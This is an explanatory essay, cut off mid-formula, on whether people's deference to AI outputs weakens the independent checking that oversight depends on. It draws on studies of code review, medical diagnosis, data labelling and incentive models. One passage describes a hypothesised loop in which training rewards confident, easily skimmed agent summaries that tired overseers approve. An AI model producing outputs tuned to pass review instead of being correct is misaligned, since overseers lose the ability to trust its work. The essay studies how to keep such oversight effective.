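# Whether human deference to AI outputs erodes the independent checking that oversight needs

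## What a human check adds to an AI's answer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements by which people find out that an AI system is wrong and can correct, restrict or retrain it. Much of AI governance depends on it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many companies promise that a person reviews their AI's output before it reaches a customer. A growing number of writers worry that this safeguard weakens as AI improves. *The oversight paradox*, published by the World Economic Forum for a general audience, warns that as people hand over more of the work, they lose the practice that made them fit to judge it, and oversight "becomes a signature". Overseers can lose information even before they lose skill, because once they stop checking, they get no new evidence about whether the AI is right.

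Suppose a company lets an AI coding agent, a program that writes and submits code with little direction, work on its billing system. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone must approve before it joins the main code. The change affects how the system calculates refunds on discounted orders. The agent attaches a summary and tests it wrote itself, all of which pass.

Suppose the reviewer tests the change on an old order from the accounts. The customer paid $80 for $100 of goods and sent half of them back, so the right refund is $40. If the new code returns $50, the company has caught an error before it cost anything. It has also learned that the agent mishandles discounts and that the agent's own tests missed this. If the code returns $40, the company has still learned something, though less, because the agent passed a test it could have failed.

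Now suppose she reads the summary, finds it sensible and approves. This saves her half an hour if the code is right, but if it is wrong, the company starts overpaying refunds. Either way, the company knows no more about the agent's reliability than before, and the log shows her approval just as it would after a successful test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems that carry out scientific research: when the log holds only accept or reject decisions, "an approved artifact and a rubber-stamped one are indistinguishable in the record".

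In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. About 61% had no recorded review, about 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, and 15.9% showed any human participation. People may have checked some of the other 84% too, since a maintainer can read code closely without leaving a comment. The low rate of visible participation also isn't clearly due to AI authorship. In projects that received both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

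### Deferring, verifying and independence

From here on, deference means accepting an AI output without gathering one's own evidence about whether it is right. Verification, or checking, means gathering evidence about an output from a source other than the AI that produced it. A reviewer defers if she approves an output based on the summary alone, and verifies if she compares a refund with the accounts or reads the code and works out for herself what it will do.

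Effort does not distinguish checking an AI's answer from deferring to it. Someone can spend an hour questioning an agent about its plan and still have only the agent's own account. In the interviews behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one participant described how even a long interaction with an AI could remain mindless. Calling something deference does not imply blame, and deferring is often sensible.

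An independent signal is a judgment whose errors are not explained by the AI's errors, so whether it agrees with the AI is evidence about whether the AI is right. The agent's own tests are a poor independent signal, because an agent that misunderstood the discount rule probably wrote the misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. Human judgment is not automatically independent either. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how hard it is for an AI to pass them without being right. Mathematical proof checkers come first, runnable tests second, and a model's opinion of its own work last. Expert human judgment comes only sixth, because an AI can mislead an expert.

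This matters for programmers who no longer read code. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) discusses Robert C. Martin, a well-known writer on programming, who announced in July 2026 that he read none of his agents' code and relied on tests and quality measures instead. Seemann first asked how anyone would then know the code was correct, then conceded that reading code never caught everything. He adds that Martin has since retracted some of what he announced. On the definitions above, Martin's method counts as verification as long as the standard in the tests does not come from the agent.

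Oversight involves more than verification. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Under this definition, a person needs both the power to stop a system and the ability to tell when to stop it.

### Where human judgments enter

People judge AI outputs at three main points. During training, developers ask people to rate outputs and then adjust the model towards those that scored well. During use, people review single outputs, such as a pull request, a diagnosis, or an agent's request for permission to delete a file. After deployment, auditors review past outputs to see how often the system was wrong.

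The harm from a careless judgment depends on who makes it. A careless reviewer lets through one bad refund rule, and a careless auditor gives the company a false error rate. A careless rater can affect everything the next model writes, because training on unreliable ratings risks rewarding answers that merely look good, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

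Developers often judge deployed agents by user behaviour, including how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop in which a tired overseer approves quickly, the developer counts the approval as a success, and further training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. They have not measured this loop in a working system. If it does occur, a reviewer who approves without checking fails to inform her company and also adds a false report of success to the next round of training.

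### The argument in five premises

Five symbols keep the reasoning short.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the AI's error rate: the share of its outputs that are wrong |
| d | the chance that a check catches an error that is there |
| c | the cost of one check, in time or money |
| L | the loss from an error that nobody catches |
| v | the share of outputs that people check |

The worry then runs as follows.

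1. Oversight finds AI errors only through information that does not come from the AI.
2. As the AI gets better, each person has less reason to check.
3. People check even less than that reason warrants.
4. Checks that lapse are not replaced by others.
5. Below some level of checking, an overseer cannot tell a reliable AI from one that has become unreliable.

Conclusion: people have to keep up a minimum of checking deliberately, because nothing else will keep it up for them.

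Premise 1 is slightly too strong. When an AI gives three different answers to the same question, the inconsistency reveals an error without outside help, and techniques built on this idea, or on having several models debate, show promising results. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that such methods cannot detect the errors a model makes consistently. An agent that misreads the discount rule every time will give answers that are consistent but wrong. A second AI helps only to the extent that it makes different errors. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), when the checking AI has the same weaknesses as the AI it checks, the share of output that counts as verified can look stable while real reliability falls. So the premise holds for consistent errors, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with.

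The reasoning behind premise 2 is that when p falls, a check has fewer errors to find, but c may not fall. A worker's reasons for checking may also differ from her employer's. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers whose private incentive to verify is too weak to produce the quality the institution wants. In that model, a direct reward for verifying reduces the damage.

Premise 3 adds automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its reliability warrants. In surveys, programmers instead report being more cautious with AI-written code than with human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. While doubts remained, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written change, compared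 with 19.4% for a human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports similar caution even when a change has passed its automated tests. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version without further explanation and 21 were more willing.

These are answers to questionnaires, and people do not always keep to standards they endorse. In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, only 48% of developers said they always verify AI code before committing it. Checking less can also be reasonable. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, though some lapses went unnoticed at the time. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence of what people do when the AI is wrong.

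The argument depends heavily on premise 4, because one reviewer's lapse does little harm if a colleague, a customer or an outside auditor checks instead. But everyone benefits from a check while only the checker does the work, a problem that the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made famous with their model of financial markets. Recent models apply the idea to AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can answer alone, accept the AI's answer or check it, and who see their colleagues increasingly accept. It calls the outcome in which the population stops checking "verification collapse". In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), reliance on AI spreads until the average person is no better off than before AI arrived. Lapsed checks are also harder to replace when there is more to check, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate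 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Such models show how lapsed checks could go unreplaced, but whether this happens in practice is a factual question.

An example with invented figures illustrates premise 5. Suppose the agent submits 1,000 changes a month, p is 2%, and a check catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8). If reviewers check half the changes, they find on average 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 8 errors a month. If a model update then triples p to 6%, they find 24, and somebody asks what has happened. But if v is only 1%, reviewers check ten changes a month. They find no errors in about 85 months out of 100 before the update and about 61 out of 100 after it. Because a month with no errors found is the normal result in both cases, the company learns almost nothing from one about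 whether p has risen.

Many errors come to light without a human check, because systems crash and customers complain, and a complaint is information from outside the AI. But a complaint comes after the company has borne some or all of L. Some errors also produce no complaint, since few customers will report a refund that was $10 too large.

### The case for deferring

Deference can still be sensible. If the AI is more accurate than the person checking it, her interventions may well make the results worse, and they take time. Studies of people working with AI often find that interventions do make the results worse. In an experiment on spotting lies, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw predictions from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, but would have been right about 89% of the time if they had followed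 the model.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for questions where people could improve on an AI's answers. They gave a set of 1,886 questions, on subjects from factual knowledge to deception, to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Sending questions to whichever side seemed more confident raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to 69.3%. Experts would presumably have done better than people recruited online, but today's leading models would also do better than GPT-5-mini.

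People can do much better by deferring to AI. In the question-answering contest in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone got slightly more than a third of the answers right. Teams of people and AIs got 81.7% right, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team. People gained mostly by replacing their own wrong answers with an AI's right ones. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AIs' answers.

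In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls the strict version of this position AI preemptionism. It holds that when an AI is reliably better than its user, its output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for this, known as the track-record argument, is that mixing in the user's weaker judgment lowers accuracy. Lange rejects preemptionism and would treat the AI's output as one weighty reason among others. Users would still defer by default, but would hold back if the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved itself, there is evidence of recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they know something the AI probably did not consider.

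Human checking can also improve accuracy when it focuses on the answers the AI is least confident about. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had an AI and a pool of human raters judge the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI scored 87.7% and the average rater 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. A defender of deference could accept this result, since it leaves about 85% of the sentences to the AI.

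As advice about a single decision, the case for deferring seems largely right. But someone has to check an AI's answers to establish that it is "reliably better". Jain and colleagues could report that their AI scored 87.7% only because careful human raters had already established which sentences were accurate. The 90% in the lie-detection study likewise depends on someone knowing who had lied. A track record consists of past checks, and it describes the model that people tested on the material they tested it on. If the billing company's agent changes with the next update, or starts handling tax rules after a year of refunds, the old record is weaker evidence about it, and new approvals add nothing to that record unless somebody has checked the agent's work.

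## When a second judgment counts as independent evidence

A check adds to an AI's track record only if the checker could have been right where the AI was wrong. Premise 1 focuses on whether the information comes from the AI, but its origin is only a rough guide to its value. A second person can make the same mistake as the AI without copying it, and a person can sometimes spot the AI's mistake using a document the AI found. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the AI and the checker make mistakes on the same cases.

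### Errors that do not move together

A checker's judgment is independent of the AI's if, given the truth, the checker is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when the AI is right. Suppose the billing company also uses an AI to decide whether each refund claim is valid. "Given the truth" means making this comparison separately for valid claims and invalid claims. Two competent judges will agree on most claims because both are usually right, and that agreement does not count against their independence.

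On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are the same answer, so nobody notices when the AI and the reviewer are both wrong. If h is the reviewer's error rate and r is the correlation between her errors and the AI's, the chance of this is

P(both wrong) = p·h + r·√(p(1−p)·h(1−h))

The first term is the chance that both are wrong by coincidence, and the second adds the errors they share. If 1 stands for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the square root is the product of the two standard deviations, and multiplying it by r gives the covariance. If error rates differ between valid and invalid claims, the formula applies to each group separately.

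Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of claims and the reviewer, working alone, on 10%.

| Reviewer's errors | Both wrong | Share of AI errors she catches (d) | Chance the AI is wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 0.5% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Partly shared (r = 0.3) | about 2.5% | 51% | 2.7% |
| Copied from the AI | 5% | 0% | 5% |

In the second row the reviewer is as accurate as in the first, yet she misses about half of the AI's errors instead of a tenth. In the third row she has adopted the AI's error rate, so h falls to 5% and r rises to 1. A manager who measured only her accuracy would conclude that she had improved. Errors are easier to catch on questions with many possible answers, because an AI and a reviewer who both miscalculate a refund will often arrive at different amounts.

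A second person's agreement does not always add evidence. Zach Barnett argues that when anyone could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than the belief of one of them alone. This applies to a reviewer who approves whatever the AI approves. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that dependent opinions are always worthless in this way. The objection has some force when the follower chose her source well. If a company adopted this AI after testing ten others, its choice is evidence that the AI is good in general, but it doesn't help identify which particular claims the AI got wrong.

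Disagreement alone is weak evidence that the AI is wrong. A reviewer who tosses a coin is independent of the AI and disagrees with it half the time, but the AI is wrong in only 5% of those disagreements, which is its overall error rate. When the independent reviewer in the table disagrees, the AI is wrong about 32% of the time. A useful reviewer therefore needs some accuracy as well as independence. High accuracy does not make a reviewer independent, since one who is right 95% of the time may be wrong on exactly the 5% of cases the AI gets wrong.

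People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or a noisy room. Variation in how hard cases are has the same effect. Suppose a fifth of refund claims are hard. The AI gets 21% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones wrong, and the reviewer gets 42% and 2% wrong. Their overall error rates are 5% and 10%. Even if neither influences the other, both are wrong on about 1.8% of claims, more than three times the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent.

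Software engineers met this problem when they wrote several versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would not fail together. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* examined 20 such programs and found that they could fail at the same time because of conceptually unrelated mistakes as well as related ones.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

A person who has an independent view can also lose it on seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both on their own and with an AI's estimate in view. On average, they moved about halfway from their own figure to the AI's, and they moved further under time pressure. With a shift of that size, an expert who would have correctly said 40% on her own would say about 50% if the AI said 60%, so her estimate would contain half of the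 AI's error.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Their two experiments, led from Columbia University, involved 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, who each judged 12 photographs of skin. The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from an ordinary mole, with help from an AI that was right on 10 of the 12. The physicians had a harder task, naming up to three possible diseases, and their AI was right about 79% of the time.

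The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two orders. In the human-first order, people diagnosed each image alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and diagnosed it again. In the AI-first order, they saw the image and the suggestion together, gave a diagnosis, then reconsidered it with the suggestion hidden. Both groups made two diagnoses and had received the same information by the end. The researchers also varied what came with the suggestion: a confidence score alone, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

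The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The estimated gap was 0.5 percentage points for lay people and 2 points for physicians. Both margins of error included zero, but the physicians' was wide enough that a gap of several points remains possible. The researchers did find a difference in how many people were "deferential", meaning that they were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Showing the AI first raised that share by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, but this was not statistically significant after controls. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in those who read the language model's explanations.

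The 19-point figure is fragile because the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups of about 19, so the rise amounts to three or four physicians. Unaided, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so many would have missed the AI's failures anyway and been counted as deferential without deferring. Low accuracy alone should not produce a difference between randomly assigned groups, but it makes the measure of deference less precise. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study after it appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first", which these numbers make plausible but do not establish.

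For oversight, a better reason to have people judge before seeing the AI's answer is that this records what they thought before the AI could influence them. Anyone can then compare their judgments with the AI's answers and see where they differ, which is useful even if final accuracy never changes. The AI-first order leaves no such record, because hiding a suggestion after people have seen it does not recover the judgment they would have made without it.

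People who commit to a judgment first can still use the AI's help afterwards. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians diagnosed cases before reviewing an AI's output, and individual physicians then corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors. They occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, but the corrections outweighed these losses. However, forming a judgment from scratch takes time, and many companies bought the AI to save that time.

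### Evidence that comes through the AI

An AI can steer people's judgments without giving a verdict, even when they could truthfully say the decision was their own. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared clinicians who had an AI's advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with clinicians who had none. One version of the AI listed plans as options. Clinicians who saw the list chose one of its plans 38.5% of the time, while unaided clinicians chose one of the same plans 15.6% of the time. When the listed plans were poor, the figures were 17.8% and 1.8%. Another version advised against certain plans as high-risk. When it wrongly advised against a good plan, the share of clinicians choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

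Material that an AI has gathered can still help people correct it. Jain and colleagues, whose raters outperformed the AI on the sentences where it was least confident, also showed raters different parts of the AI's work on those sentences. Showing only search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages helped most. These raters did not see the AI's verdict. Their accuracy was 79.3% where the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, and 64.0% where it was wrong, compared with 61.5%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. Showing two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts removed both the over-reliance and the benefit.

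Premise 1 therefore needs amending. Information that reaches the overseer through the AI can still expose the AI's errors, as long as the content comes from elsewhere and she draws her own conclusion from it. But an AI that showed only the quotations favourable to its answer might well mislead her. The benefit may also fade with practice. In a later round, when the raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate.

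Even a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's answer may not provide an independent check, because both may have relied on the same source. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes this problem in courts. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. However, jurors in a trial all see the same evidence, so adding jurors can cancel out individual misreadings but can't remove the chance that the evidence itself is misleading. If the billing AI and its reviewer both work from a policy page that gives last year's discount rule, she can calculate carefully, agree with the AI and still be wrong. Checking the customer's contract would tell her more than agreement from ten more reviewers using the same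 page.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists wrongly treated an AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. Anyone who makes this mistake will take too much reassurance from the AI's agreement. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall. Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but seeing contextual information that the AI lacked did.

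### Suggested labels in training data

The damage is greater when the judgment becomes training data. Developers need many labelled examples, and to save money they often let a model suggest each label and ask people to correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how this affects the labels. They hired 410 people online, most of whom labelled quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions. Five people read each of 200 quotes and chose the themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines, and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

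The overlap between the crowd's labels and GPT-4's was 40% when people worked without suggestions and between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the screen displayed them. One theme, people basing their decisions on data, went from 4 occurrences to 19. The researchers used the crowd's labels to grade GPT-4 with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model both for finding the right labels and for avoiding wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

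Laziness does not seem to explain the shift, since annotators with suggestions spent no less time on each quote and failed basic comprehension questions about as often as the others. The suggestions may even have improved some labels by pointing to themes that people had overlooked. The task was subjective and unaided annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so there were no firm correct answers to measure errors against. Either way, the aided labels cannot show whether GPT-4 was right, because GPT-4 helped produce them.

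Survey researchers have long used the term dependent verification for cases where a checker sees the first coder's answer before giving her own. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI-suggested labels in *Bias in the Loop*, which reports an experiment where some suggestions contained deliberate errors. They cite earlier studies showing that people who label without suggestions tend to make random errors, while people who correct suggestions make more systematic ones. Researchers often judge label quality by how much annotators agree, which overstates quality when every annotator has seen the same suggestion.

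The difference matters because developers rely on having several raters to cancel out individual errors. If five raters are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of the AI and of one another, their majority is wrong on 0.9% of items. Suppose instead that seeing the AI's suggestion makes each rater repeat its error about half the time, as in the second row of the table above. On the items the AI got wrong, the majority is also wrong about half the time, so five raters correct the AI no better than one. A model trained on those labels learns some of the AI's errors as right answers. If the developer also tests the new model on labels made this way, it will score well for repeating those errors.

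### A weak independent checker or a strong dependent one

Companies often have to choose between a more accurate checker and a more independent one. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes/no answers. One checker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the AI. The other is wrong only 4% of the time, but 35 of its 40 errors are on questions the AI also gets wrong. Another AI model could easily be this second kind of checker.

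| Per 1,000 answers | Weak, independent | Strong, dependent |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 40 | 15 |
| False alarms | 190 | 5 |
| Errors if the checker has the final word | 200 | 40 |
| Errors if someone investigates every disagreement | 10 | 35 |

If the checker has the final word, the strong checker is clearly better, because she makes slightly fewer errors than the AI, while the weak checker would make four times as many as the AI. The case for deferring to the AI holds in this situation.

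The order can reverse if each disagreement leads to an investigation that settles the matter. The weak checker then catches 25 more errors but prompts 210 more investigations, or about 8.4 for each extra error caught. She is more useful if missing an error is more than 8.4 times as bad as running an investigation. That is unlikely for a $10 refund but easily true for a wrong dose of a dangerous drug.

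The weak checker can also be better for learning how reliable the AI is. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she disagrees with it at a rate D = p + h − 2ph, where p is the AI's error rate and h is hers. A company that knows h can therefore calculate p = (D − h)/(1 − 2h). Here D is 23% and h is 20%, which gives the correct 5%. The strong checker disagrees with the AI on only 2% of answers, so the AI looks much more reliable than it is. If an update adds errors that the strong checker shares, that 2% will not change. However, the weak checker's estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in h. If she is actually wrong 22% of the time and the company believes it is 20%, the calculation gives 8% instead of 5%. The company therefore has to test her on cases with known answers before using her to measure the AI.

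Jain and colleagues' raters were realistic weak checkers. They were less accurate than the AI overall, but their errors only partly overlapped with its errors. Giving them the quotations described above raised the combined accuracy of people and AI from 89.3% to 91.3%. Using the AI's confidence to choose which cases people check makes good use of scarce human attention, but it cannot reveal the errors that the AI makes confidently. To find those errors, someone has to check the AI's confident answers too.

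## Why checking pays less as the AI improves

A check is least likely to find a mistake in the answers an AI gives confidently. As the AI improves, it gives more answers like these, and a careful reviewer spends more of her day confirming correct answers. Premise 2 is that people then have less reason to check. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly that reason disappears, and why it disappears sooner for the reviewer than for her employer.

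### When a check is worth its cost

A check prevents a loss only if the output is wrong, which has probability p, and the check reveals the error, which has probability d. It then saves L. The average saving is therefore p × d × L, and a check is worth making when

p·d·L > c, or equivalently p > c/(d·L)

The rule leaves out false alarms, which make checking slightly less worthwhile. It also leaves out what the company learns about its AI from checking, which is a separate reason to keep checking some outputs.

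Suppose that an uncaught error costs the billing company $1,000 on average, and that a quick check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. The threshold is then 5/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.625%, or one error in 160 changes. If the agent's error rate falls below that, checking every change costs more than it saves.

The reviewer's own threshold may be higher. Suppose she bears all of the effort of checking but only a tenth of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus or a share of the clean-up. For her, L is $100, and the threshold is 5/(0.8 × 100) = 6.25%, or one error in 16 changes.

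| AI error rate (p) | Value of a $5 check to the company | Value of a $5 check to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $8 |
| 2% | $16 | $1.60 |
| 0.5% | $4 | $0.40 |

When the AI's error rate is between 0.625% and 6.25%, skipping the check is in the reviewer's interest but not the company's. At 2%, reviewers who skip all 1,000 of a month's changes save $5,000 of effort and let through $16,000 of losses that they would have prevented by checking. An AI whose error rate halves every year would take more than three years to cross this range.

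Premise 2 is therefore right as long as d, L and c stay the same, but they may not. Companies tend to give a better AI bigger jobs, and if L rises tenfold while p falls tenfold, a check is worth as much as before. Better tools may also make checks cheaper. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the company's threshold doubles to 1.25%, so checking becomes less worthwhile even though each error does as much damage as before.

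The rule also requires knowing p. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they experiment too little.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Below the company's threshold, deferring is the right policy for catching errors, and a large trial in breast cancer screening supports a partial version of that policy. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings. A second reading is worth doing only because missing a cancer does so much harm. Many countries are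 also short of breast radiologists to do it.

The Swedish researchers used AI to decide which mammograms needed the second reading. The software gave each one a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In earlier studies of the same software, the top tenth contained 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening.

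In the interim results, covering about 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the comparison group's 83,231. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The rate of false alarms was the same. In the AI group, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the comparison group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than about 18%.

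The hospital removed almost half of its human readings and detected more cancers, which is strong evidence that losing a check is not always harmful. However, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested removing the second human check and doesn't show what would happen without the first.

The headline results also don't show how well radiologists caught the AI's errors. Radiologists could see the AI's risk score as they read, so their judgments were not independent of it. Overall detection can rise even if people become worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses. In an invented example that almost exactly matches the trial's totals, the AI gives a high score to 85 of 100 cancers. AI support raises radiologists' detection of those 85 from 75% to 88% and lowers their detection of the other 15 from 65% to 35%, so total detection rises from about 74% to 80%.

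There is some evidence that this can happen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers in which median detection of cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study used only 60 mammograms, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a clinic.

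The Swedish researchers could tell that their arrangement worked because they had half of the women screened without AI and followed both groups for at least two years to see which cancers emerged. A hospital that switched every patient to AI-supported reading would have no comparison group. If a software update then made the AI worse, the hospital would have to detect the decline from cancers that turned up later.

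### Losing useful information without making a mistake

Good advice can also make a decision worse by discouraging people from finding out more. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives an AI's advice and then decides how much more information to pay for. She reasons perfectly and knows exactly how reliable the AI is. They measure the quality of her final decision without subtracting what she spent on information, because an employer or a patient often sees only the decision.

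In their main example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. Not treating is worth 0 in every case.

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | +3 |
| Mild | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |

Treating everyone would do harm on average, so without AI the doctor runs tests. Her decisions are then worth 0.364 per patient, and the tests cost her 0.244, which leaves 0.120. If an AI identifies every severe case without error, she treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 per patient, and stops testing. Treating all the others would harm two patients for every one it helped, and finding the mild cases among them would cost her more than it is worth to her. The mild patients, some of whom her tests used to find, therefore go untreated. Her decisions are worth 17.6% less than before, but with no testing costs,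 her net gain rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

The AI in this example is never wrong and the doctor has no bias, so improving the AI's accuracy or the doctor's training would not prevent the loss. Whether the hospital is worse off overall depends on how much it values her time. She saves 0.244 by no longer running the tests, and her decisions are worse by 0.064. The hospital is therefore worse off only if it values the saving at less than about 26% of what it is worth to her.

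Chen and colleagues also prove that, in their model, AI advice can never make decisions worse when there are only two possible states of the world, such as a refund claim being valid or invalid. The harm requires a third possibility, such as the mild cases above, that the AI's advice leaves unresolved. It can also be tiny. In their example of sorting patients into four categories, decisions become only 0.6% worse. More informative advice can at first make decisions worse, but they improve again as the advice approaches full information. Chen and colleagues show that this kind of harm is possible but don't estimate how common it is.

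*Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who can do a job herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. In the paper's standard example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to her and 26 more to the institution, which also bears 30% of the cost of her effort.

For example, a worker might be so poor at spotting AI errors that checking is useless to her. Using the AI lowers her chance of success by 10 percentage points, so she loses 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 and will hand over any job that would take more than 1.4 in effort. If a job takes 2, she gains 0.6 by handing it over. The institution loses 26 × 0.1 = 2.6 from the lower success rate and saves 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in effort, so it ends up 2.0 worse off.

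A better AI can make this worse. Suppose another job takes 1 in effort. With the 65% AI, the worker does it herself. If the AI improves to 70%, she loses only 0.7 by handing the job over, so she does that and comes out 0.3 ahead. The institution loses 1.3, saves 0.3, and is 1.0 worse off than it was with the 65% AI. This problem disappears once the AI matches the worker's 75%. Unchecked delegation then leaves the institution no worse off than it was before AI, though checking might still make it better off.

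The change can also be sudden. In the basic model, the worker's gain is proportional to the share of work she hands over, so she hands over either everything or nothing. A small improvement in the AI can switch her from one to the other. The switch is gradual if each additional handover has a greater downside for her than the last. Real workers probably fall between these two cases, but a manager who expects checking to decline slowly might get little warning.

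The paper shows how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician's readings of chest X-rays as an example. With AI, the clinician spent about a third less time on each case and matched the experts' verdict on 15 of 38 cases, compared with 17 without it. That pattern is consistent with the model, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

### Paying people to stay vigilant

An employer could try to close the gap between the two thresholds by paying reviewers for accurate work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this gets more expensive as the AI gets better, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize the problem in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

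In their model, a worker receives an AI's answer and chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking it, from 0 to 1. She finds and corrects an error with probability q(e). If she puts in no effort, she submits the AI's answer unchanged. The employer can't see her effort. The final answer is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

Take the simplest case, where q(e) = e and effort costs her e²/2. If the employer pays a reward R for each right answer, she chooses e to maximise

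R(1 − p + p·e) − e²/2

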